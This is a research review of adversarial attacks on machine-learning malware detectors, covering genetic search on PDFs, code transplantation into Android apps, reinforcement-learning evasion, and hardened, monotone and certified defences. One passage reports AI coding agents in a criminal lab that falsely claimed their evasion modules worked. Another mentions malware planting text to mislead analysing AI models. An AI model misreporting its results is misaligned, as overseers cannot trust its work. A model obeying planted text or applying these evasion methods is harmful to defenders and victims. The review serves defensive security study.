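- For the network trained on 30% malware, 100 extra apps reduced evasion from 73% to 67%.
- For the one trained on 50% malware, 250 extra apps reduced it from 69% to 68%, and smaller numbers made almost no difference.
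- For the networks trained on 30% and 40% malware, 250 extra apps raised evasion to 79%.

The first result is doubtful because the paper's own table of attacks lists 63%, not 73%, for a network of that design and training mix. If 63% is the correct starting figure, retraining made the network easier to evade.

### When the attacker can remove features

Many malicious programs are compressed or encrypted, which hides their contents from static analysis. Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, therefore studied a detector with dynamic features. A commercial anti-malware engine ran 2.37 million Windows files in an emulator and recorded their system calls and the text they unpacked in memory. The researchers selected 50,000 yes/no features from these records.

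Their attacker also knows the whole network and changes one feature at a time, but can remove features typical of malware as well as add benign ones. Removing features worked better than adding them. A malware author who can rewrite part of the program may therefore achieve more than Grosse and colleagues' attack did.

The evidence for this is weak, however, because Stokes and colleagues did not modify any malware. They assume that a malware author could achieve the same effect another way, for instance by saving data to a file instead of the Windows registry, and they concede that removing important malicious content might make the program harmless. They also consider the result fairly encouraging for defenders, since removing a feature takes more work than adding one.

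Among their defences, a majority vote of three or five networks worked best, even against an attacker assumed to know every network. Distillation came second. Networks with more layers were harder to fool than those with one hidden layer, but were no more accurate overall.

### Genetic search on working PDFs

These two attacks follow gradients and produce a list of features. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, needed no gradients and worked on real files throughout. They attacked a public copy of PDFrate and also Hidost, the RBF-kernel detector that Šrndić and Laskov had presented in 2013 as very hard to evade.

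The attacker can submit any number of files and sees the score of each, but not the detector's weights or its exact features. Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had some benign PDFs to borrow material from and knew that the detectors used the structure of a PDF.

The method is genetic search, which imitates evolution. It starts with 48 randomly altered copies of a malicious PDF. A sandbox, meaning an isolated virtual machine, opens each copy and records whether it still contacts the same internet addresses as the original. Each copy x then receives a fitness value. For PDFrate, whose scores run from 0 to 1, this is

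fitness(x) = 0.5 − score(x) if x still behaves maliciously, and the lowest possible value if not

The search keeps the fitter copies, replaces the broken ones with working ones, alters them all again, and repeats this for up to 20 generations. A positive fitness means the file works and evades the detector. A file that scores 0.9 has a fitness of −0.4, so lowering its score to 0.8 counts as progress even though PDFrate still flags it.

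The search found an evasive version of each of the 500 PDFs for both detectors. On one desktop computer, it took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost. Sandbox testing took up most of that time. The sandbox could test about 1,000 files an hour, so an average search ran at most about 270 sandbox tests for PDFrate and 80 for Hidost. Later searches were faster because Xu and colleagues reused sequences of changes that had worked on earlier files.

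Every successful file had passed the sandbox check, so by design 100% of them still worked. The check covered only network activity, but this was the behaviour that mattered because the malware's purpose was to download more malware.

Adding ordinary pages to one malicious PDF lowered its PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43. The increase in the number of fonts, from 0 to 70, had the largest effect. Most malicious PDFs in the training data had no fonts because their creators had not bothered to include any text, so the detector had learned to associate a lack of fonts with malware. Xu and colleagues doubt that any such superficial feature can be made robust, and recommend features based on what a file does.

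The results also contradict the claim about Hidost, which rested on a test that only added benign features. Xu and colleagues found 2,859 files that evaded Hidost, and in 761 of them the only changes were additions, so an attacker could evade Hidost without removing anything.

Xu and colleagues selected the 500 files from 10,980 malicious PDFs. They excluded most of them because the malware showed no network activity in their sandbox. They also left out files that either detector missed from the start. Hidost caught only 502 of the 1,384 files that reached this stage, so an attacker could have used most of them against it unchanged. The final 500 exploited just two vulnerabilities in one PDF reader. Xu and colleagues argue that the selection does not make evasion look easier than it is, since a real malware author would know how to check his own malware.

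The versions that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 PDFs, but the versions that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. Hidost examines a file's structure, and changes to that structure also alter many of the counts and positions that PDFrate uses. The changes that evaded PDFrate had little effect on the structural features.

### Attackers who see only the verdict

Genetic search depends on the detector's score, so a defender might stop it by reporting only "malicious" or "benign". Xu and colleagues considered this defence but doubted it would help much against an attacker who could guess the type of features the detector used and train a similar one.

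*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes an attack that uses a detector's verdicts without needing its scores. The attack counts how many changes a file needs before the verdict flips, and treats files that need fewer changes as closer to evasion. A sandbox checks that the file still behaves maliciously. The attack evaded the PDF detectors PDFrate and Hidost for every file in the test, and did better than earlier methods that used the detectors' scores.

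Anderson and colleagues attacked a detector of Windows programs under similar conditions, but without a sandbox. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent chose from a list of changes that should not affect what a program does, such as adding unused content or compressing the file. It could make up to ten changes per file, and received a reward of 10 if the detector accepted the result and 0 otherwise. After training with 50,000 changes, it attacked 200 new files in each of four groups.

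The detector combined many decision trees and caught about 90% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The table compares the agent with a program that chose changes at random from the same list.

| Type of malware | Evasion, trained agent | Evasion, random changes |
|---|---|---|
| General collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

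The agent had learned very little that was useful. The largest difference, three points, amounts to about six files and could easily be chance. The study is stronger evidence that the detector was sensitive to a few simple changes than that reinforcement learning is a good way to find them.

The attack was also easier than the "completely black-box" one described in the paper's summary, because the agent's input included the same features of each file that the detector used. Anderson and colleagues expected this to make their results better than a real attacker's.

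The changes also broke some of the malware. Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evasive files from the general collection, and only eight worked properly. Ten files are too few to estimate the true share, but the failures show that a change that is harmless in principle can break a real program. Some malware deliberately breaks the rules of its file format, and the software that edited the files did not always handle such malware correctly. The Android attack also relies on reasoning that its changes are harmless, although adding a line to a manifest is a much simpler edit.

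Commercial products also detected fewer of the altered files. For the general collection, the median number of products on VirusTotal that flagged a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after the agent's changes and to 16 after random changes. Anderson and colleagues caution that VirusTotal does not run the products' full protection, and some of the altered files may no longer have worked.

They also retrained the detector with 1,543 evasive ransomware files, which reduced the agent's success on ransomware from 12% to 8%. They did not adapt the agent to the new detector. The editing software had left recognisable traces in the files, so the detector may partly have learned to detect those traces instead of the malware.

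### Knowledge and freedom to change the file

All these attackers want the detector to accept malware it would otherwise flag. In the Berkeley taxonomy, their attacks are all exploratory integrity attacks. The attackers differ in what they know and what they may change.

| | Knowledge | Level in Papernot and colleagues' grid | Permitted changes | Evasion | Did the malware still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
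| Grosse and colleagues | The whole network | Architecture | Up to 20 additions to the manifest | 35–84% | Not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | Scores | Oracle | Additions, removals and replacements | 100% | Yes, in a sandbox |
| *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* | Verdicts | Oracle | Additions, removals and replacements | 100% | Yes, in a sandbox |
| Anderson and colleagues | Verdicts, and the detector's features | Oracle | Up to ten changes from a fixed list | 10–24% | Eight of ten files |

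The most successful attackers in these studies had only an oracle, although the grid ranks an attacker with the full network well above one with an oracle. They also had far more freedom to change the file. Some of the evasive PDFs took more than 300 changes, while the Android attacker could make 20 and the Windows attacker ten. The PDF attackers could also remove material, because they could check in the sandbox whether they had broken something. The studies used different detectors and file types, so comparing them does not show how much of the difference in success comes from this freedom.

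The two PDF studies allow a fairer comparison because they attacked the same two detectors. One attacker saw scores and the other saw only verdicts, and both evaded the detectors every time. Hiding the score therefore did not protect these detectors from an attacker who could submit as many files as needed. It might still help where queries are limited. Maiorca and colleagues note that genetic search needs many queries and a sandbox run for each altered file.

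## Attacks that must produce working programs, and what real attackers do, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 researchers had published dozens of defences against small changes to images, and many presented them as improvements in security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked which attackers these defences would stop. They found that more than fifty papers used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it only within a fixed distance of the original, and wins if the classifier mislabels it. They also looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, and found no convincing example.

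A popular example in those papers was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. But someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

### What the attacker has to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by the limits on what they can submit.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
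|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that people cannot detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
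| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A malware author needs a working program, but can start from any program, change it as visibly as they like, or write a new one. Gilmer and colleagues thought it implausible that a malware author would accept a limit on how many of the defender's features they could change. Two papers on malware defences, including one by Grosse and colleagues, had assumed such a limit. Companies often deploy learned malware detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them, and use them to catch known families or sort files for human analysts.

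An attacker who can choose which input to start from may not have to alter it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained image classifier was less accurate on unaltered photographs than an ordinary one, so an attacker submitting photographs at random would need about 8 attempts on average to find an error, compared with about 21 for the ordinary classifier.

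Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' digit network with changes larger than it was trained to resist. The network failed every time when they altered only the background pixels but set no limit on the size of the change. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle required no knowledge of the network and fooled it after a median of six attempts.

### The case for testing small changes

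Ian Goodfellow, who had helped devise the fast gradient sign method, co-authored the paper but disagreed with part of it. He argued that how many errors a classifier makes on ordinary inputs matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and transfer it to other models. He would weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack by estimating how often attackers appear. In one comparison of image classifiers, one defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

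Small changes also make a convenient minimum test. A slightly altered image of a 3 still shows a 3, so a researcher can label thousands of attacked images automatically. An attacker with more freedom can still make small changes, so a classifier that fails this test will also fail against stronger attackers.

Passing the test means much less. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended resisting small changes as a toy problem, and hoped that solving it would help solve others. By 2018 the best defences trained directly on small changes, and they did not seem to resist other kinds.

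For malware, even failing the test is weaker evidence, because a small change to a feature list may not correspond to any working program.

### From a feature list back to a program

Huang and colleagues asked in 2011 how an attacker could build a real object to match a chosen list of features. Pierazzi and colleagues, who used Drebin as their target, gave the question a mathematical form in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Let φ be the procedure that turns a file z into a feature list x, so that φ(z) = x. For software, φ has no simple inverse and no useful gradient, so an attacker cannot trace a desired change in the features back to a change in the file. The attacker has to search through changes to the file itself.

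Let T be a sequence of such changes and T(z) the altered file. Pierazzi and colleagues say that anyone designing an attack should state four constraints on T:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the file still does what the attacker needs. No method can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so the definition relies on a set of tests that both must pass.
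- Plausibility means that the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the evasion survives any cleaning the defender does before classification, such as deleting unused code.

The table applies the constraints to two earlier attacks and to the one that Pierazzi and colleagues designed.

| | Grosse and colleagues (Android) | Xu and colleagues (PDF) | Pierazzi and colleagues (Android) |
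|---|---|---|---|
| **Available transformations** | Add lines to the manifest | Add, remove or replace parts of the file | Add code from benign apps |
| **Preserved semantics** | Assumed, because the code stays the same | Sandbox checks for network activity | The added code never runs |
| **Plausibility** | At most 20 additions | A PDF reader can still open the file | The added code comes from real apps |
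| **Robustness to preprocessing** | A defender can remove permissions that the code never uses | A defender can ignore fonts and other superficial features | Built to survive the removal of redundant code |

Pierazzi and colleagues consider the manifest attack weak because a program could find the additions without any machine learning, by comparing the app's permissions with its code.

### Side-effect features

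A change to a real file often alters features that the attacker did not mean to alter. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η. If δ is the change the attacker wanted, the altered file has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Suppose a malicious app sends text messages and starts at boot, but does not read the phone's identity number. The invented five-feature detector gives it a score of 3 + 1 = 4 and flags it, since the threshold is 3. The attacker wants to add a help page, which should lower the score to 2. He finds two benign apps with help pages to copy. One help page contains code that reads the phone's identity number to recognize the customer, and the other comes with a language menu.

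| | Intended change | Side effect | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | – | – | 4 | flagged |
| Plan on paper | Help page (−2) | None | 2 | passes |
| Help page from the first app | Help page (−2) | Reads identity number (+2) | 4 | flagged |
| Help page from the second app | Help page (−2) | Language menu (−1.5) | 0.5 | passes |

Side effects can therefore help or hurt the attacker, who usually can't calculate them exactly in advance but can allow for them by aiming for a score well below the threshold. For example, adding a separate language menu to the app with the first help page would lower its score to 2.5, low enough to pass despite the unwanted feature.

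The keyword position that shifted when Šrndić and Laskov enlarged a PDF was a side-effect feature too.

### When a working evasion exists

Write f for the score minus the threshold, so that a file passes if f is below zero. The attacker's problem is then to

minimise f(x + δ + η) over all T that satisfy the four constraints

Let Ω be the set of feature changes the attacker's situation allows. Pierazzi and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a successful attack.

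A necessary condition for evasion is that some δ in Ω makes f(x + δ) negative. If Ω includes every change an attacker can make to the feature list, and none of them evades the detector, no real file will either. This gives defenders a reason to study feature lists, but Ω may be too small. Grosse and colleagues allowed 20 additions, but a real attacker could make more, so a detector that withstood 20 could still be unsafe.

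An attack certainly exists if such a δ exists and, for every change δ in Ω, the attacker also knows a valid T that produces exactly that change:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ

Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately. Software rarely meets it, but an attack can still succeed. For example, the help page from the second app evades the detector even though it does not produce exactly the planned change.

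### Transplanting code between Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack meant to satisfy all four constraints. It copies pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones, a technique called automated software transplantation. They attacked Drebin's linear classifier and a hardened version based on a design by Demontis and colleagues. The hardened version spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew both classifiers completely.

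The attack first collects five pieces of code for each of the 500 features with the strongest benign weights. It inserts each piece into a nearly empty app to estimate its side effects, and discards any piece that looks malicious overall. For each malicious app, it then selects the pieces that lower the score most, counting only features the app does not already have. No piece may add more than one permission, or any permission that Android classifies as dangerous.

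The data consisted of 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps, of which the ordinary detector caught 5,330 and the hardened one 4,108. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked each detector using only the malicious apps it had caught. In some runs they stopped as soon as an app was classified as benign, and in others they continued until its score was typical of a benign app.

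| Detector | Target score | Apps altered without software errors | Evasion among those apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Just benign | 89.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Typical of benign apps | 85.0% | 100% |
| Hardened | Just benign | 80.4% | 100% |
| Hardened | Typical of benign apps | 73.3% | 100% |

The success rate was between 73% and 90% if the apps that the editing software could not process count as failures. Pierazzi and colleagues blame these failures on bugs in a research tool and see no theoretical limit on the attack. That is plausible, but the errors became more common when the attack had to add more code, so a real attacker would probably run into them too. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

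The altered apps could still install and start on a simulated phone. Pierazzi and colleagues did not test whether the apps still did harm, and relied on the fact that the added code never runs. This is better evidence that the malware still worked than Grosse and colleagues had, but weaker than the sandbox check on the PDFs, which tested for the malicious behaviour.

The results also cast doubt on Demontis and colleagues' use of the number of changed features to measure the attacker's effort. The attack had to change more features to evade the hardened detector than the ordinary one, but the resulting apps differed little in size and complexity. This is probably because one piece of transplanted code can add many features at once.

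The hardened detector also missed 31% of the malware before any attack, compared with 10% for the ordinary one, so it was more vulnerable to the test set attack. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute part of the hardened detector's lower accuracy to their own implementation.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

These experiments show what a well-informed attacker could do to a research detector. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given adversarial machine learning low priority. The co-authors included Pierazzi and Hyrum Anderson, who had led the reinforcement learning attack on Windows malware detectors. The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that real attackers guess.

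Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that used a deep learning detector to find phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords and card numbers. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data.

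Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reprints their counts, which include 20 pages with cropping, 13 without a visual logo, 8 with patterned backgrounds and 3 with masking. People have known about such tricks for decades. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) analysed 6,000 detection failures by hand and also found that removing the logo is enough to defeat a detector that identifies pages by their logos.

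The phishing evidence shows that simple tricks can work against a commercial detector, but it is a poor test of whether anyone uses gradients. The experts examined only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. A gradient attack that succeeded in pushing the score as low as possible, as Biggio and Roli recommend for security tests, would produce a page that the detector accepted with high confidence, so the experts would never see it. It is also impossible to tell from a finished page how the attacker made it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* notes that certainty would require asking the attacker. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the title's question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

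They also cite a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they already knew about phishing. Most theory measures an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which leaves out this human skill and time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort.

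They also describe Facebook's multi-layered spam detection system. The early layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and the final decision draws on several layers and arrives after a delay. The oracle in Papernot and colleagues' grid is much more helpful to an attacker, because it answers every query about a single model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, also note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger systems.

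*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector.

However, an attacker can search for an evasion without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could replace the gradient calculation by trying random changes and keeping the best, with the rest of the attack much the same. Xu and colleagues' genetic search worked this way. In 2019, security researchers got malware past a commercial machine-learning antivirus product by adding material from a harmless program. Some malware authors have planted text in their files to mislead AI models that analyse them, which requires no gradients either.

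Any search of this kind needs feedback from the detector. Carlini (2021) says malware differs from the usual academic setting because attackers have almost no query access, do not know the features or the model, and gain nothing from keeping the mathematical distance from the original input small. If he is right about query access, even a gradient-free search would be difficult in practice.

### AI-linked malware on customers' computers

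Two reports from security companies in 2026 provide evidence about malware itself, although neither counts gradient attacks. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malicious or suspicious files with some connection to AI, ranging from ransomware that uses a language model to cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Only 12 of the files, about 3%, appeared on customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files that security teams had submitted to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI brand name.

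Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several researchers believe a language model partly wrote. The most widespread was a fake recipe app, which appeared at more than 50 organisations. It carried a valid digital signature, so static detection did not flag it at first. Palo Alto's software blocked it after detecting an unusual signer and contents that looked compressed or encrypted, and after analysing it in a sandbox. Signing a program is a simple way to make it look legitimate and requires no knowledge of the classifier.

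Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but does not help it evade detection. Its figures support a narrower conclusion, that far fewer AI-linked files reach real targets than the number in public collections suggests. The figures provide little evidence about the attackers described by Huang et al. and Papernot et al., because someone could use a surrogate and gradients to disguise malware that has no other connection with AI, and the file would not be among the 405. The team also searched for exact copies, so it would have missed a version with even one altered byte, and attackers evade detection by altering files. The records of customers' computers end in June 2025, so they do not cover the following year.

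Arctic Wolf, another security company, reports that 39% of the AI-assisted samples it studied went undetected by signature-based antivirus products when they were collected. This result is compatible with Unit 42's findings, because a newly written file often matches no existing signature, but it doesn't show that the files would have evaded a learned detector.

### A criminal's testing lab

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes an attacker who systematically tested malware against security products. One virtual machine ran Sophos software, another ran software from its competitor CrowdStrike, and a third ran neither, for comparison. The project also targeted Microsoft's built-in protection. AI coding agents searched security companies' blogs for techniques, wrote test programs and recorded the results, while people reviewed the work and directed the next round. The project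 produced nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 techniques.

According to the agents, most attempts failed at first, but almost every module succeeded after several rounds. Sophos found that the recorded output did not necessarily support this. Rafe Pilling, its director of threat intelligence, told Help Net Security that false statements by the language models had probably contributed to the discrepancy (*Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*). Even so, the agents had reduced weeks of repeated testing to days. Sophos (2026) reports that the operator later used the lab's output to deploy ransomware and steal data.

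In Papernot and colleagues' grid, this attacker is at the oracle level. At least one criminal therefore had the query access that Carlini thought malware authors mostly lacked, and got it by running the products on their own machines. Barreno and colleagues had warned of this kind of private testing in 2006.

But this attacker's testing was not private. One of the lab's machines had registered under a customer's account and was sending alerts about files in a test folder, which is how Sophos discovered the lab. Nelson and colleagues' query algorithms had the same weakness.

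Sophos describes a cycle of building, testing and revising, and does not mention a surrogate model or gradients. Its account does not establish that the attacker fooled a learned classifier, because these products also monitor behaviour and use other checks. One lab is also not enough evidence to judge how common such testing is. Sophos analysts investigate thousands of incidents a year. In the 12 months to June 2026 they tagged 86 cases for possible AI involvement, and Sophos confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. Those figures would not include an attacker who tested the same products on machines that sent nothing back to the manufacturer.

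## Hardened malware detectors and how they fare under attack, 2018 to 2026

Most attacks on malware detectors add harmless material to a file. Some researchers have responded by building detectors that such additions do not affect. Others train detectors on malware modified to evade detection, or prove that changes up to a certain size cannot alter a detector's verdict.

### Scores that cannot fall

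If a detector has no negative weights, no addition can lower its score. Researchers call such a detector monotone. Setting the two negative weights of the invented five-feature detector to zero leaves

score = 3 × (sends text messages) + 2 × (reads the identity number) + 1 × (starts at boot)

The malicious app now scores 6 whatever its author adds, even if the author knows every weight. But the detector can no longer treat any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. A harmless app that reads the identity number, starts at boot, and has a help page and a language menu used to score −0.5. It now scores 3, so the detector flags it. Raising the threshold would clear that app but let through malware that only sends texts.

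Íncer Romeo and colleagues proposed monotone classifiers for malware in 2018. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) report in *More Is Never Less* that the approach lowered the detection rate by about 13%, which Íncer Romeo and colleagues considered the trade-off for security.

Herzog and colleagues repeated the measurement on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it from July 2022 to December 2024. The strongest of their five attacks was Pierazzi and colleagues' code transplantation, with up to 100 pieces of benign code per app. They calculated how the added code would change the features, but did not build the modified apps. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100.

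| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (weighted sum) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network of Grosse and colleagues | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the mathematics, so they mainly confirm that the researchers built the detectors correctly. They also cover only malware that a detector caught before the attack. With an F1 score of 38.4, either the share of malware caught or the share of alarms that are correct is typically below 40%.

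In a neural network, every layer must be monotone. When Herzog and colleagues removed the negative weights from the last layer only, the attack still succeeded every time.

MalSets, their own detector, replaces the sum over features with a maximum. If the invented detector scored each app by the highest weight among its features, again with no negative weights, the texting app would score 3 however many help pages it had. The harmless app that the monotone sum flagged would score only 2, because two weak signs of malware would no longer add up to a strong one. MalSets takes a maximum in each of 200 channels and combines the results using weights that cannot be negative.

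MalSets also uses a language model to turn the name of any feature into numbers, whereas the other detectors use only 10,000 features chosen during training. Having more features helps because a monotone detector cannot flag a malicious app without also flagging every harmless app that contains all the same features. That problem affected 32% of the malware with 10,000 features and 3% with all of them. Even so, MalSets lost 20% of its F1 score by becoming monotone, not much less than Drebin's 23%, so its lead over the monotone version of Drebin comes mostly from having a better ordinary version. The decision trees lost 37% and the neural network lost 65%.

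Herzog and colleagues also disguised every malicious app and let the disguised apps into the monthly retraining. The ordinary version of MalSets then scored 36.7, or 30.3 if the attacker also kept the apps from being picked for labelling. The monotone version stayed at 38.4.

The guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes suspicious features. Herzog and colleagues consider removing them without breaking the malware an open problem, but Xu and colleagues had already removed material from malicious PDFs, which still worked afterwards.

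### When adding to a file lowers a feature

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that a monotone score protects a detector if the attacker's changes can never lower a feature. Many common features fail this condition. For example, if 20 of a file's 100 bytes are zeros, the share of zeros is 20%. Adding 100 nonzero bytes cuts it to 10%, which lowers the score if this feature has a positive weight.

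Gimenez and colleagues compared a standard set of several thousand Windows features, which includes such shares, with 40 features chosen because an attacker can hardly reduce them. They ran eight automatic attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious files the detector had caught. In the table, AUC measures how well a detector separates malicious from benign files across all thresholds (50% is guessing, 100% is perfect). "Resisted" is the share of files for which every attack failed.

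| Classifier | AUC, 40 features | Resisted | AUC, standard features | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone decision trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On the standard features, the monotone detectors were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones. On the 40 chosen features, the monotone detectors were impossible to evade, but the ordinary detectors were almost as hard to evade and far more accurate. The choice of features seems to explain most of this resistance, but the attack lasted only one minute, so the ordinary detectors might not withstand a better one.

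The paper also argues the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one by first transforming its features. The proof builds the new features from the robust detector's own scores, so it doesn't show how to find a robust detector. Gimenez and colleagues therefore tried to learn the transformation from 1,033 attacked files. For example, if an attacker can swap one system call for an equivalent, one count falls and the other rises, but their sum stays the same, so the detector can safely use it. The resulting neural network resisted 96% of the attacks and had an AUC of 93.0%. Its guarantee holds only if the training examples cover every effect the attacker's changes can have.

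### Training on attacked malware

Adversarial training lets a detector keep its negative weights, but it does not guarantee that the detector will resist attack. Grosse and colleagues had earlier tried one round of it on Android malware and gained little. In 2018, Al-Dujaili and colleagues applied the min-max approach of Mądry and colleagues to Windows programs, describing each program only by which of 22,761 system functions it uses.

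In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) hardened seven Android detectors against a much stronger attack. Their attacker is a reinforcement learning agent that repeatedly chooses between adding a piece of benign code to an app and submitting the app to the detector. It sees only the detector's verdict, and it learns beforehand on a surrogate detector trained on different apps. Papernot and colleagues' grid has no level for this attacker, which has both similar data and access to the target.

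With at most 20 queries per app, the agent got 78.8% of the malware through, averaged over 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target. Under the same rules, Pierazzi and colleagues' method got 65.2% through, and random choices got 59.4%. Most of the success therefore came from the supply of benign code and the repeated queries, and learning added about 19 percentage points. The rules also favoured the new attack, because two of the older attacks normally use the target's scores but here had only the surrogate's.

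To harden the detector, McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker full access to it. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new agent, collected every app that evaded the detector during that training, and retrained the detector on those apps. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. The table shows the average evasion rates after hardening.

| Detectors hardened with | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by Pierazzi and colleagues' attack |
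|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Pierazzi and colleagues' attack always adds the code that lowers the score most, so it keeps using the same few pieces. The agent learns by trial and error and produces more varied examples, which is probably why training on them hardened the detectors more. A detector called HCC did worse than the averages suggest, still letting through 51.2% of the malware in Pierazzi and colleagues' attack after hardening with REPLICANT. This hardening also lowered the average F1 score in the first month of use from 80.4 to 74.8.

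In another test, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with only half of the code pieces. REPLICANT then evaded them 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time when it could use all the pieces. The detectors had apparently learned to resist those particular pieces rather than added code in general. A monotone detector resists any added code, including code its designers have never seen.

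### Certificates by majority vote

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the detector's classification of a particular file. Most certificates for malware detectors come from smoothing, in which the detector classifies many incomplete versions of the file and takes a majority vote.

In 2023, Saha and colleagues built a certified detector that classifies parts of a file separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose such a detector cuts a file into 20 blocks, of which 16 look malicious and 4 benign. An attacker who rewrites five blocks can change at most five votes, which leaves 11 against 9, so the file is still classified as malicious. Rewriting six blocks could produce a tie. The drawback is that each vote is based on a small part of the file, and the harmful code may fill only a few blocks.

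Inserted bytes cause a further difficulty because they shift everything after them into different blocks. *RS-Del* (2023) avoids fixed blocks by deleting bytes at random before MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, classifies what remains. The arithmetic for insertions is short. Let p be the probability of deleting each byte, and let μ be the share of incomplete copies of the original file that the network flags. If an attacker inserts r bytes, then

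share flagged after the attack ≥ μ × pʳ

because the random deletions remove all the inserted bytes with probability pʳ, and what remains is an incomplete copy of the original. With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.95, the right-hand side stays above one half for up to 128 inserted bytes. The network then has to judge each file from 0.5% of its bytes. To cover 10,000 inserted bytes with the same μ, it would have to judge a two-megabyte file from about 130 bytes.

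An attacker who copies in part of a benign program adds far more than 128 bytes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes certificates from random deletion as meaningful only against small edits. Gimenez and colleagues write that smoothing significantly lowered the accuracy of a Windows malware detector, but they give no figure.

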